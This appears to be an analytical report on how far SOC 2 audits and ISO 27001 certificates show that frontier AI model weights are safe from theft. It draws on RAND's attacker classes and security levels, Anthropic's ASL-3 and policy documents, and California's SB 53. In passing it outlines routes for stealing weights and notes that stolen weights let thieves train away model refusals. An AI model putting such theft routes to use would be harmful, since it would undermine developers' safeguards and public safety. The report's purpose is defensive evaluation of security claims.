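# SOC 2 and ISO 27001 as evidence that AI model weights are protected

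## What does it mean to claim that model weights are protected?

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are two ways for outsiders to examine a company's information security. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives a signed opinion (an attestation) on the company's own statement about its safeguards. ISO 27001 (in full, ISO/IEC 27001) is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body audits an organisation's management system against it and issues a certificate. Business customers commonly ask their suppliers for one or the other. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers hold these credentials too, and some cite them as evidence that their model weights are hard to steal. How far the credentials support that argument depends on what it claims and on what the theft of weights would mean.

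### What a thief gains

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Training starts from a fixed design, the architecture, and repeatedly adjusts the weights against a very large body of data until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, put the size of leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow.

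Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research behind the model. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but RAND thought a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

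Someone who steals a model's weights can also escape most of the developer's safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights to itself sells access through an app or a programming interface, so every request passes through machines it controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists safeguards that rely on this control: classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users, and a continual search for ways around both. A stolen copy runs without them. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away. Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, wrote that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards". NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Department of Commerce, observed that people can run openly published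 weights on their own or rented computers, which limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse, and the same is true of stolen weights.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights. A company can change a stolen password, but stolen weights keep working for whoever holds them and can be copied perfectly. Legal takedown requests may slow the spread of weights shared publicly, though NTIA noted that a model's size and use affect how well they work. They do nothing about a copy on a thief's private servers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and referred to press reports from March 2023 about a Meta model and from January 2024 about a Mistral model.

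Protection therefore has to work before the copy leaves, or while it is leaving. The size of the files helps the defender, because a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice and slow down than the theft of a short document. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this property and proposes a scheme to lengthen a covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years. Commercial use makes protection harder, because the developer cannot keep the weights offline when customers expect the model to answer at any hour.

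### Claim, argument and evidence

Hazardous industries such as nuclear power support claims of this kind with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. AI developers have begun to adopt the practice. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the safety case in Google DeepMind's framework is an "assessable argument" that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a governance body within the company must approve it before general release. Anthropic's policy doesn't use the term, but it similarly recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that theft of its weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone.

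A safety case might claim that *an organised criminal group would probably fail to steal these weights*. This claim specifies an asset (these weights), an attacker (an organised criminal group), an event (theft) and a degree of confidence (probably). Changing any of these changes the claim. "These weights", for instance, may be in several places at once. RAND considers five settings: training, research, the developer's internal use, service to the public, and installation at another organisation's site. A claim that holds in the first four can fail in the fifth.

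The argument connects the claim to facts that someone can check. For example, it might start with the routes the group could take to copy the weights, such as running its own code on a machine that can read them, using the credentials of a person with access, recruiting such a person, or compromising a supplier. It would then conclude that the group would probably fail because, on each route, a safeguard would stop the group or the defenders would notice in time to cut off the transfer.

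The evidence backs the individual steps: configuration records, access logs, the results of simulated attacks, an auditor's report.

A case that model weights are protected can fail in two ways. The evidence may be wrong, as when a company's policy requires a safeguard that its engineers have switched off. Or the evidence may be sound but not enough to support the conclusion. For example, if every employee of a developer logs in with a physical security key, that is good evidence of protection against an attacker who has bought stolen passwords, but not against an employee who takes a bribe. RAND lists 38 techniques, in nine categories, for stealing weights, including software flaws, stolen credentials, tampering with suppliers, physical intrusion and the recruitment of staff. It concludes that strong security against one category does not protect an organisation from the others.

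### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

"An organised criminal group" is still vague, since it could mean two people with a rented server or a syndicate with paid staff. RAND dealt with this by sorting attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind a single operation. The table gives the definitions from the 2024 report, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints unchanged. Each row describes the upper end of its class.

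| Class | Team | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the organisation |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
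| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; or, for the insider, access to sensitive resources |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, and state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
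| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access that took decades to develop |

An operation's resources determine its class, and the labels are only illustrations. A hacking group famous for large thefts falls into OC2 when it uses the same attack on thousands of companies. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. The budgets cover one operation and exclude earlier investment. That matters most for the highest classes, where a state may already own the tools it needs and so pay much less for the next theft than the tools cost to develop.

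In this report, a *determined attacker* is one who targets the developer in particular, adapts to its defences, and has at least the resources of OC3. Attackers in the two lower classes mostly move on when a target is difficult to attack.

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that each should stop.

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) |
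| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, where the attack is untargeted or takes moderate effort (OC2) |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) |
| SL5 | Supports a plausible claim to thwart most of the top-priority operations that the most cyber-capable institutions mount (OC5) |

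An SL4 system stops only "most" of the operations it is meant to resist, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 operations of that standard a year. RAND's definition of SL5 drops the word "likely" and requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system meets that level. RAND does not give a percentage for "likely" at any level.

This scale makes the sample claim much more definite. The criminal group is now up to ten experienced professionals with several months, a million dollars, good attack infrastructure and nobody on the inside. The claim is also narrower than SL3, because RAND placed disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer could therefore protect its weights from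 the criminals but not from its own staff, and so fall short of SL3.

The number of attempts also matters. RAND asked experts how feasible each technique was for a single operation, and warned that the chance of at least one success rises when many operations of the same class take place. As a hypothetical example, if each of *n* independent attempts at the weights has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40 per cent for ten attempts and 64 per cent for twenty. It is therefore much harder to support the claim that nobody in a class of attackers will succeed this year than the claim that one group would probably fail.

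The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) and six government information security specialists, and settled disagreements through repeated rounds of comment and workshops. The experts agreed far more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. RAND also suspected that its estimates might be too low, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scale is therefore fairly well supported for claims about criminal groups, but it is an informed guess for claims about major intelligence services.

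Developers and researchers still commonly use RAND's levels two years after they were published. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models pass certain capability thresholds. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version of the framework sets a "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND in July 2026, extended the scheme from weights to research secrets. They call the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from the new ones.

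### Outcomes and lists

All five definitions describe an outcome by stating who would fail to obtain the weights, and leave open how the developer achieves it. A compliance standard instead sets out what an organisation must have in place, including rules, procedures, responsible people and records. Each such item is usually called a *control*, meaning a specific safeguard or procedure, such as a requirement that a second person approve any access to the weights.

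An auditor can check a control directly by reading the approval rule, drawing a sample of past requests and seeing whether a second person signed each one. The claim that ten skilled criminals would fail to steal the weights can't be checked in the same way, because it is a prediction about people who will look for whatever the rule does not cover. If they take over the server beneath the approval system, they never file a request, so the auditor's sample shows no violations.

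RAND partly combines the two approaches by attaching a benchmark to each level, a list of measures that experts estimated to be the minimum for a system at that level. RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that they should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such lists, to reveal whether an organisation consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level. A developer that lacks several of the minimum measures for SL3 has a weak case for SL3, but one that has them all still has to argue that they suffice.

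Controls designed to achieve a security outcome can still leave it uncertain whether that outcome has been achieved. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out controls designed to stop an OC5 attacker, as additions to a catalogue maintained by the US standards agency NIST. The first draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help, and whether any long-distance network link can withstand such an attacker. A developer could therefore carry out every control in the draft without knowing whether its staff vetting was good enough or its long-distance links were secure against that attacker.

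RAND saw risks in both flexible and prescriptive frameworks. A flexible framework lets each organisation set its own requirements, so a company can follow it faithfully and still be insecure, and different companies can reach very different ideas of what robust security requires. A prescriptive framework can lead an organisation to focus on the listed items instead of its particular needs. RAND found the risks of flexibility tolerable where a company risks mainly its own money, but much less so where a breach could harm the public, as the theft of a dangerous model's weights could.

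SOC 2 and ISO 27001 assess the controls an organisation has in place. Neither names an attacker the organisation must be able to stop. A developer that cites them as evidence that its weights are secure is using evidence about controls to support a claim about an outcome. That is reasonable to attempt, since controls are what stop attackers, but it needs an argument showing how, in RAND's words, "an organization's security measures translate into actual security". The question is whether what the audits test can support that argument, and for which attackers it would hold.

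## How do AI developers cite SOC 2 and ISO 27001?

An AI developer that mentions a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that it follows the security practices business customers expect of a supplier. It may also be offering proof that someone outside the company has audited its controls. Or it may be arguing that its weights are hard to steal and citing the credential as evidence.

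A safety case for model weights needs the claim about theft, which can be false even when the other two points are true. A developer's wording around a credential usually shows whether it is making that claim.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 report

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the company's credentials twice, for two different purposes. Anthropic published the report alongside its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to explain a new tier of protection. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are Anthropic's tiers, separate from RAND's security levels. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was such a model but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

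The stated goal of the security half of ASL-3 is for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted techniques. The scope excludes states that target Anthropic in particular, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders.

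Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which it defines as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This definition depends on access, not skill, so the exclusion is broader than the term suggests. Because RAND's SL3 covers these insiders, a developer could fully meet the ASL-3 standard without reaching SL3.

Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. Two of them carry most of the argument that is specific to weights.

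The first is a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the secure environment where the weights are kept. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy them out in about 33 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the same copy would take about 23 days, which gives the defenders far more time to notice and block the traffic. The limit helps even if the attacker has already got past the other defences. In May 2025, however, Anthropic called its version of this control, the one most closely connected to theft, "preliminary" and described it as more experimental than the rest. It expected to reach, "over time", limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

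The other is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to authorise the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic reasons that this makes an attacker who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. It should also hinder an employee who wants to steal them, although Anthropic defines such a person as a sophisticated insider, whom the ASL-3 claim doesn't cover.

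The credentials appear later in the report, under the heading "Existing guidance". The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to align "where appropriate" with published guidance, such as RAND's report on weights, recommendations from government agencies, and frameworks such as SOC 2. (The list included ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, but not ISO 27001.) In response, Anthropic wrote that it had achieved several attestations and certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2 (a cloud security credential), ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. It introduced them by saying that many of its measures are standard practice at other companies, so it presents the credentials as little more than evidence of baseline security.

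Under the next heading, "Audits", Anthropic cites the same four credentials again, this time as evidence that outsiders examined the company, because they "required audits". The section also gives evidence that bears more directly on the weights. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, though Anthropic does not name the auditors or describe what they found. Anthropic also promised to work regularly with penetration testers and red teams, as the standard's audit criterion called for.

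Anthropic ends the security half with a table that matches its measures to the standard's criteria. The table lists "compliance attestations and certifications" in the row for existing guidance and "external validation and auditing" in the row for audits. Both entries rest partly on the same examinations, so a reader who treats them as separate support for the claim about theft will count one SOC 2 examination twice.

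Anthropic does not write anywhere in the report that its credentials show the weights to be hard to steal. The table places them under a standard whose goal is protection from theft, so they support that claim indirectly, but they add little. Without the four credentials, Anthropic could still have shown alignment with existing guidance through the NIST control catalogue and a secure software development framework, both of which it also cites. It could still have shown outside scrutiny through the design audits, the penetration tests and its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It would have had much less evidence of protection against an attacker already inside the network if it had left out the egress limits and two-party control. Anthropic does not state whether any of the four audits tested those two controls.

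Anthropic's earlier ASL-2 standard, for less dangerous models, already called for "external validation like SOC 2 compliance" as part of ordinary infrastructure security. It aimed for a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", which is close to RAND's wording for SL2. Here SOC 2 comes closest to serving as evidence of protection against theft, as one of several measures that together should stop opportunists. But if ASL-2 already included SOC 2, other measures must explain why ASL-3 should also stop organised criminals.

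Anthropic was also more guarded about theft than about misuse. In the half of the report on deployment, it said it believed its safeguards met the standard for resisting misuse. It made no similar statement in its discussion of security, where it listed further work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". That item matters a good deal because a determined attacker will look for exceptions.

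### After the policy rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier editions defined each ASL by a goal and a list of required controls, and the ASL-3 list included alignment with frameworks such as SOC 2. In its Risk Report of the same month, Anthropic said it had found the lists "overly rigid". It dropped them but kept the tiers and goals.

The credentials still appear in the Risk Report, but in weaker terms. In 2025 Anthropic said it had "achieved" them. In the Risk Report it wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with frameworks including SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. An organisation can align itself with a standard without being audited, so this sentence describes only baseline practice. It does not show that Anthropic had lost its credentials, since a company can hold a certificate and still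 use the vaguer wording.

Anthropic says it aligned with SOC 2 and ISO 27001 while "extending these to address AI-specific risks to model weights". It would not need to extend the frameworks if it thought they already dealt with those risks, so by its own account they are a starting point for protecting weights.

The extensions are a list of ten controls, none of which is a certificate or an audit. The list again includes egress limits and two-party approval, along with cloud rules that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter and a requirement that privileged accounts log in again every hour. Another control rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so an attacker with stolen credentials can't use them from his own machines. Anthropic ties each control to something an attacker might do. It also repeats that sophisticated insiders and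 state attackers with novel techniques are out of scope, and admits that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

The Risk Report also suggests why credentials are convenient to cite. Anthropic removed part of its description of the approval system from the public version for public safety reasons. A detailed description of a control may help an attacker, who would learn almost nothing from the name of a certificate. The public therefore gets the least detail about the evidence most relevant to theft. The February edition is no longer the newest, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a 186-page Risk Report that the company released in August.

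The July 2026 version of the policy has a table of the protections Anthropic recommends for each level of model capability, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 is in it. For the lowest capability threshold, Anthropic suggests precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. Under the policy, Anthropic will also commission a third party about once a year to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separately, outside experts will review the reasoning in some Risk Reports. Their review is required when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has cut significant information from the public version. These experts could check whether the argument about theft holds up.

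Anthropic presents its credentials more confidently on its Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises its practices for the public. As of July 2026, it stated there that it engages independent assessors "to evaluate the effectiveness of our cybersecurity measures" and makes the resulting attestation and compliance documents available on its Trust Center website. This is proof of an audit, but the word "effectiveness" could lead a reader to take it as proof of resistance to theft. Anthropic's statement doesn't specify what the measures are effective at, or against whom.

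Anthropic also asks for certificates as a customer. According to the Hub, vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure must keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold "recognized certifications". The August 2025 edition mentioned only unspecified "inspection and control measures" for its supply chain (Anthropic, 2025). Certificates are a sensible way to screen suppliers when there are too many to examine one by one. The conditions were more specific for the partners closest to the weights, those that run Anthropic's models on their own systems. Under the ASL-3 report, they had to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, protections against insiders, penetration testing and approval of access.

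Companies can stretch the meaning of a credential in their publicity, as Anthropic did when it announced its ISO 42001 certificate. Anthropic said that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, had issued the certificate, and hoped that it would give partners and the public further assurance of the company's "strong commitment to AI safety". Readers can check that the audit took place, but an audit of a management system can't establish a commitment that broad. Whether someone could copy the weights is a separate question from that commitment.

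### What California asks developers to publish

Until 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves whether to discuss standards in their safety documents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches a list of subjects, and three of these correspond closely to the three uses of a credential:

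- national and international standards, and the industry's agreed best practices (baseline practice);
- the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well the safeguards against them work (proof of an audit);
- cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders (resistance to theft).

Because these items are separate, a developer can address each without connecting them. It could name ISO 27001 under standards and describe its egress limits under cybersecurity without saying whether ISO 27001 makes its account of those limits more believable. The law asks for a description in each case. According to Mayer Brown's summary, it does not require a developer to hold a certificate or reach a particular level of security.

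The strength of the duty on standards may depend on how one reads it. According to Mayer Brown, developers must describe how they "approach" standards, which a company could do by explaining why it follows none. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says they must describe how they "incorporate" standards into the governance of their frameworks, which seems to assume that they use some. Under either reading, the developer chooses which standards to discuss. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that developers must update the framework at least once a year, so their statements should be reasonably current.

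According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents. The California State Assembly's definition of these incidents includes certain cases in which a frontier model's weights are accessed without authorisation or exfiltrated. A certificate does not help a developer describe its response, because the response begins after the controls have failed.

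Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. In a post introducing it, Anthropic said that the framework covers how it protects model weights, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue as a separate, voluntary document. It also praised SB 53 for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. That flexibility makes companies harder to compare, because two developers can comply fully while placing quite different emphasis on their credentials.

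### Other developers and outside raters

Developers' safety policies differ in content and age, so Anthropic's wording can't represent the rest of the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published policy, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and tracks these policies. A copy of METR's index from March 2026, on Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* page, dates OpenAI's policy to April 2025 and those of Meta and Microsoft to February 2025. All three predate SB 53 taking effect, so a developer's current statement on standards may be in a separate compliance document, as Anthropic's probably is.

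Google DeepMind bases its target, "Security Level 2+", on RAND's SL2, not on a credential. The target specifies which attackers should fail to steal the weights, but the label is no better evidence than a certificate that they would fail. A developer could make a stronger case by combining such a target with test results and citing SOC 2 only for the routine controls that auditors had checked.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, considers weight security. In an assessment of how companies treat risk, Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard clearly defines which attackers are in scope and which are not. It listed existing guidance and audits among the standard's requirements, along with threat modelling, access controls, monitoring and adequate resources. The assessment gives credentials little prominence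 compared with the named attackers, which seems the right order of importance.

However, the assessment relies on what Anthropic has published. It takes the requirements from the company's framework and cites the company's system card (the document that accompanies a new model) as evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs under ASL-3. A rater working this way can reward a developer for being specific and spot one that says nothing about attackers, but can't discover that a control has been switched off or that an exception has been left open for months. If a developer cites its SOC 2 report and the rater then credits the developer for being audited, both statements rest on the same audit, and its value depends on what the auditor tested.

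## What does a SOC 2 report test?

For a SOC 2 examination, a company's managers describe a system and the promises they have made about it, choose controls to meet those promises, and sign a statement that the controls do so. An accounting firm then examines the statement and gives an opinion on it. Both the managers and the firm use the criteria in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for accountants in the United States. The AICPA revised its guidance on the criteria in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged, according to a briefing from the accounting firm EY, *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022).

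Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who know the system, such as customers, business partners and regulators, according to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to written testimony for an inquiry into cybersecurity and health benefit plans. Some organisations publish theirs anyway. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR, a research organisation, evaluates AI models. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026) covers a software platform for designing materials. Insight Assurance signed both reports. Neither METR nor QuesTek is a frontier developer, though METR holds confidential information about unreleased models.

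### From description to opinion

In its description, the company lists the infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures that make up the system, and sets the system's boundary. METR included its production platform and excluded developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. An AI developer can also choose its boundary, so the machines that hold its weights may or may not be included.

The description also lists the company's *service commitments*, the promises it has made to customers about the system. METR lists six: restricted access, intrusion detection, vulnerability scans and penetration tests, procedures for handling incidents, encryption, and rules for keeping and deleting data.

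Many of the SOC 2 criteria end with the words "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that these objectives are the company's commitments to customers and the system requirements that go with them. An AI developer's customers mostly want protection for their own prompts and files. The weights belong to the developer, which may have promised its customers nothing about them. An auditor who measures controls against promises about customer data will still test some controls that also protect weights, such as login rules, but need not ask whether they would stop someone from stealing a model.

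Next, the company chooses controls to meet each criterion, including any numbers in them. METR allows itself three days to remove a departing employee's access, and it requires passwords that follow "the company's policy". The auditor checks whether METR follows its own rules, and must also judge whether the controls are suitably designed, so a company should not pass with a policy that allows blank passwords. But a three-day delay that seems reasonable for office software is very long when the departing employee could copy a model's weights within an hour.

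Management then signs its assertion, "to the best of our knowledge and belief", that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate. The auditor, who must be independent of the company, studies the system, considers where the assertion is most likely to be wrong, gathers evidence and writes the opinion. The opinion offers *reasonable assurance*, which accountants use to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the controls themselves gave reasonable assurance that the company would keep its commitments. Insight gave no percentage for either. In both reports, it also warned that every system of control has limits, including "the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls", which a thief would try to achieve.

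### What the criteria cover

The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nine series of criteria, CC1 to CC9, apply to all five categories. The security category consists only of these, and the other four add their own criteria. METR and QuesTek were examined only on security, while the travel company ATPI (2025) was examined on security and availability.

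| Series | Criteria | Subject | A control that METR listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 5 | Integrity, board oversight, competence, accountability | Background checks on new employees |
| CC2 | 3 | Communication inside and outside the company | Written agreements that tell customers about security commitments |
| CC3 | 4 | Risk assessment | A formal risk assessment at least once a year |
| CC4 | 2 | Checks on whether the controls work | Annual self-assessment of controls |
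| CC5 | 3 | Selection of controls, and policies to carry them out | Annual review of security policies |
| CC6 | 8 | Logical and physical access | Quarterly review of who has access |
| CC7 | 5 | Detection of, and response to, security events | Intrusion detection on the network |
| CC8 | 1 | Changes to systems | Testing and approval before a change goes live |
| CC9 | 2 | Business disruption and vendors | Cybersecurity insurance |

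The first five series, CC1 to CC5, contain 17 of the 33 criteria. The AICPA took these 17 from a general framework for internal control, so they concern good management broadly. Only the other 16, in CC6 to CC9, deal mainly with computer systems, vendors and recovery. A long list of controls doesn't mean much by itself, because a company can list the same control under several criteria. METR's vulnerability scanning, for example, appears under eight.

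Under each criterion, the AICPA lists *points of focus*, which are examples of how a company might meet it. They are far more specific than the criteria, so a reader who mistakes them for requirements will overestimate what the examination tests. The AICPA states that neither managers nor auditors have to assess whether the company addresses each one. The 2022 revision made several of them more detailed, especially on threats, vulnerabilities and access, but EY confirms that companies still don't have to meet them all.

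Confidentiality seems to be the optional category that best fits weights. The AICPA's definition can include trade secrets and intellectual property that a company reserves for its own staff, so a developer could designate its weights as confidential and ask the auditor to examine how it protects them from creation to disposal. The label "SOC 2 Type 2" doesn't show whether the developer did this. A report that covers only security is still relevant, because the AICPA's definition of security mentions theft and unauthorised removal of information.

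### Access and detection

The CC6 criteria are the most relevant to theft. CC6.1 requires a company to use its software and infrastructure to restrict access to protected information. CC6.2 requires it to authorise users before giving them credentials, and to remove the credentials when the authorisation ends. CC6.3 covers permissions and requires companies to consider least privilege (people get only the access their work needs) and segregation of duties (no one person controls a whole sensitive process). Two-party approval for access to weights would fit under CC6.3, but the criterion does not require it.

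The rest of the series covers physical access (CC6.4), equipment disposal (CC6.5), threats from outside the system (CC6.6), the movement of information (CC6.7) and malicious software (CC6.8).

CC6.7 matters most for a model's weights. It requires a company to restrict the "transmission, movement, and removal of information" to authorised people and processes. This could cover a limit on egress bandwidth, and the criterion's first point of focus mentions tools that prevent data loss. METR listed three controls under CC6.7: encryption of portable devices, central management of mobile devices, and encrypted transmission over public networks. None of them limits how much data can leave. Insight found the design of METR's controls suitable for METR's commitments, and it may well have been. A developer with terabytes of weights to protect could offer the same three controls, and whether they sufficed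 would depend on the developer's commitments and the auditor's judgement.

A company's actual security can also be better than the controls in its report. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the company's central login service accepts only FIDO2, a phishing-resistant standard for security keys and similar devices. The matching control in the 2025 report allows "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys", where MFA means a second proof of identity. That wording covers FIDO2 but also much weaker arrangements. The blog post therefore gives more information about how hard METR's accounts are to steal, although no auditor signed it.

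Under CC7, a company must look for new vulnerabilities and risky configuration changes (CC7.1), monitor its systems for anomalies (CC7.2), decide whether an event counts as an incident (CC7.3), respond (CC7.4) and recover (CC7.5). The points of focus under CC7.2 include stolen credentials and unauthorised actions by authorised staff, both of which could be used to steal weights. But CC7.2 sets no deadline for detection, so a company that noticed an intrusion a week later could still argue that its monitoring worked as designed. Late detection may be good enough for an attack that damages a database, because the company can restore it under CC7.5, but not for the theft of weights, which recovery can't undo.

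### Penetration testing

SOC 2 does not require a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system. It also does not require a vulnerability scan, which is much less demanding because it uses software to check for known flaws. The AICPA mentions scans in a point of focus under CC7.1. A point of focus under CC4.1 lists penetration testing, ISO certification and internal audits as examples of how managers might check their controls.

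METR's SOC 2 report lists penetration tests of its production environment among its commitments to customers, but not among its controls for CC4.1. The controls it lists for that criterion are annual self-assessments, annual risk assessments, a vendor management programme, and vulnerability scans. METR may well have commissioned the penetration tests anyway.

If a company lists penetration testing as a control, the auditor checks the control as the company wrote it. A control such as "The company commissions a penetration test every year" counts as working if the auditor sees a contract and a report from the testers, even if the testers reached every server within a day. CC4.2 requires the company to report any weaknesses found to the people responsible for fixing them, and the auditor can check that it did.

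### One date or a whole period

A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single date, which for METR was 1 August 2025. Insight signed the report that December. It concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but did not test whether they did. METR's blog calls the result a "certification", a common term for SOC 2 reports that suggests a pass mark rather than an accountant's opinion.

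A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, which for QuesTek ran from March 2025 to February 2026. Unlike a Type 1 report, it includes the auditor's tests and their results. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023), a model Type 2 report, has four parts: management's assertion, the description of the system, the auditor's report, and the tests with their results. The tests and results are the most useful part for judging a claim about weights, but readers of a trust page or a safety framework rarely see them. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion on how the controls operated but leaves out the tests.

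Even a Type 2 opinion covers only a past period. Insight warned in both reports that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, or that compliance may deteriorate. METR had two near-misses, in March and May 2026, well after the date of its Type 1 opinion, and disclosed them in August (METR, 2026).

### Exceptions and opinions

An *exception* is a test in which the auditor found that a control did not work as the company had described. For example, a company promises to remove departing employees' access within three days, and the auditor finds one who kept it for three weeks.

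An auditor can give a clean opinion despite finding exceptions. Insight gave QuesTek an *unqualified* opinion, the usual clean result, in a report that also has a section for management's responses to "the noted exceptions". Insight did not examine those responses and gave no opinion on them. The auditor judges whether the controls worked "in all material respects", so an unqualified opinion leaves room for failures that the auditor considers minor or that other controls made up for. ATPI and the technology company ANS (2025) also published Type 2 reports with a section for management's response to exceptions. Three reports are a small sample, but they suggest that exceptions are fairly normal in SOC 2 reports.

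If the problems are serious, the auditor can give a *qualified* opinion, which accepts the company's assertion except for a stated matter, or an *adverse* one, which rejects it. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, and the AICPA's guide for auditors includes a model report for this case, *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*. A company with any of these results can still truthfully say it has undergone a SOC 2 examination, so "we have a SOC 2 report" is a weaker claim than "we have an unqualified Type 2 opinion with no exceptions in our access controls".

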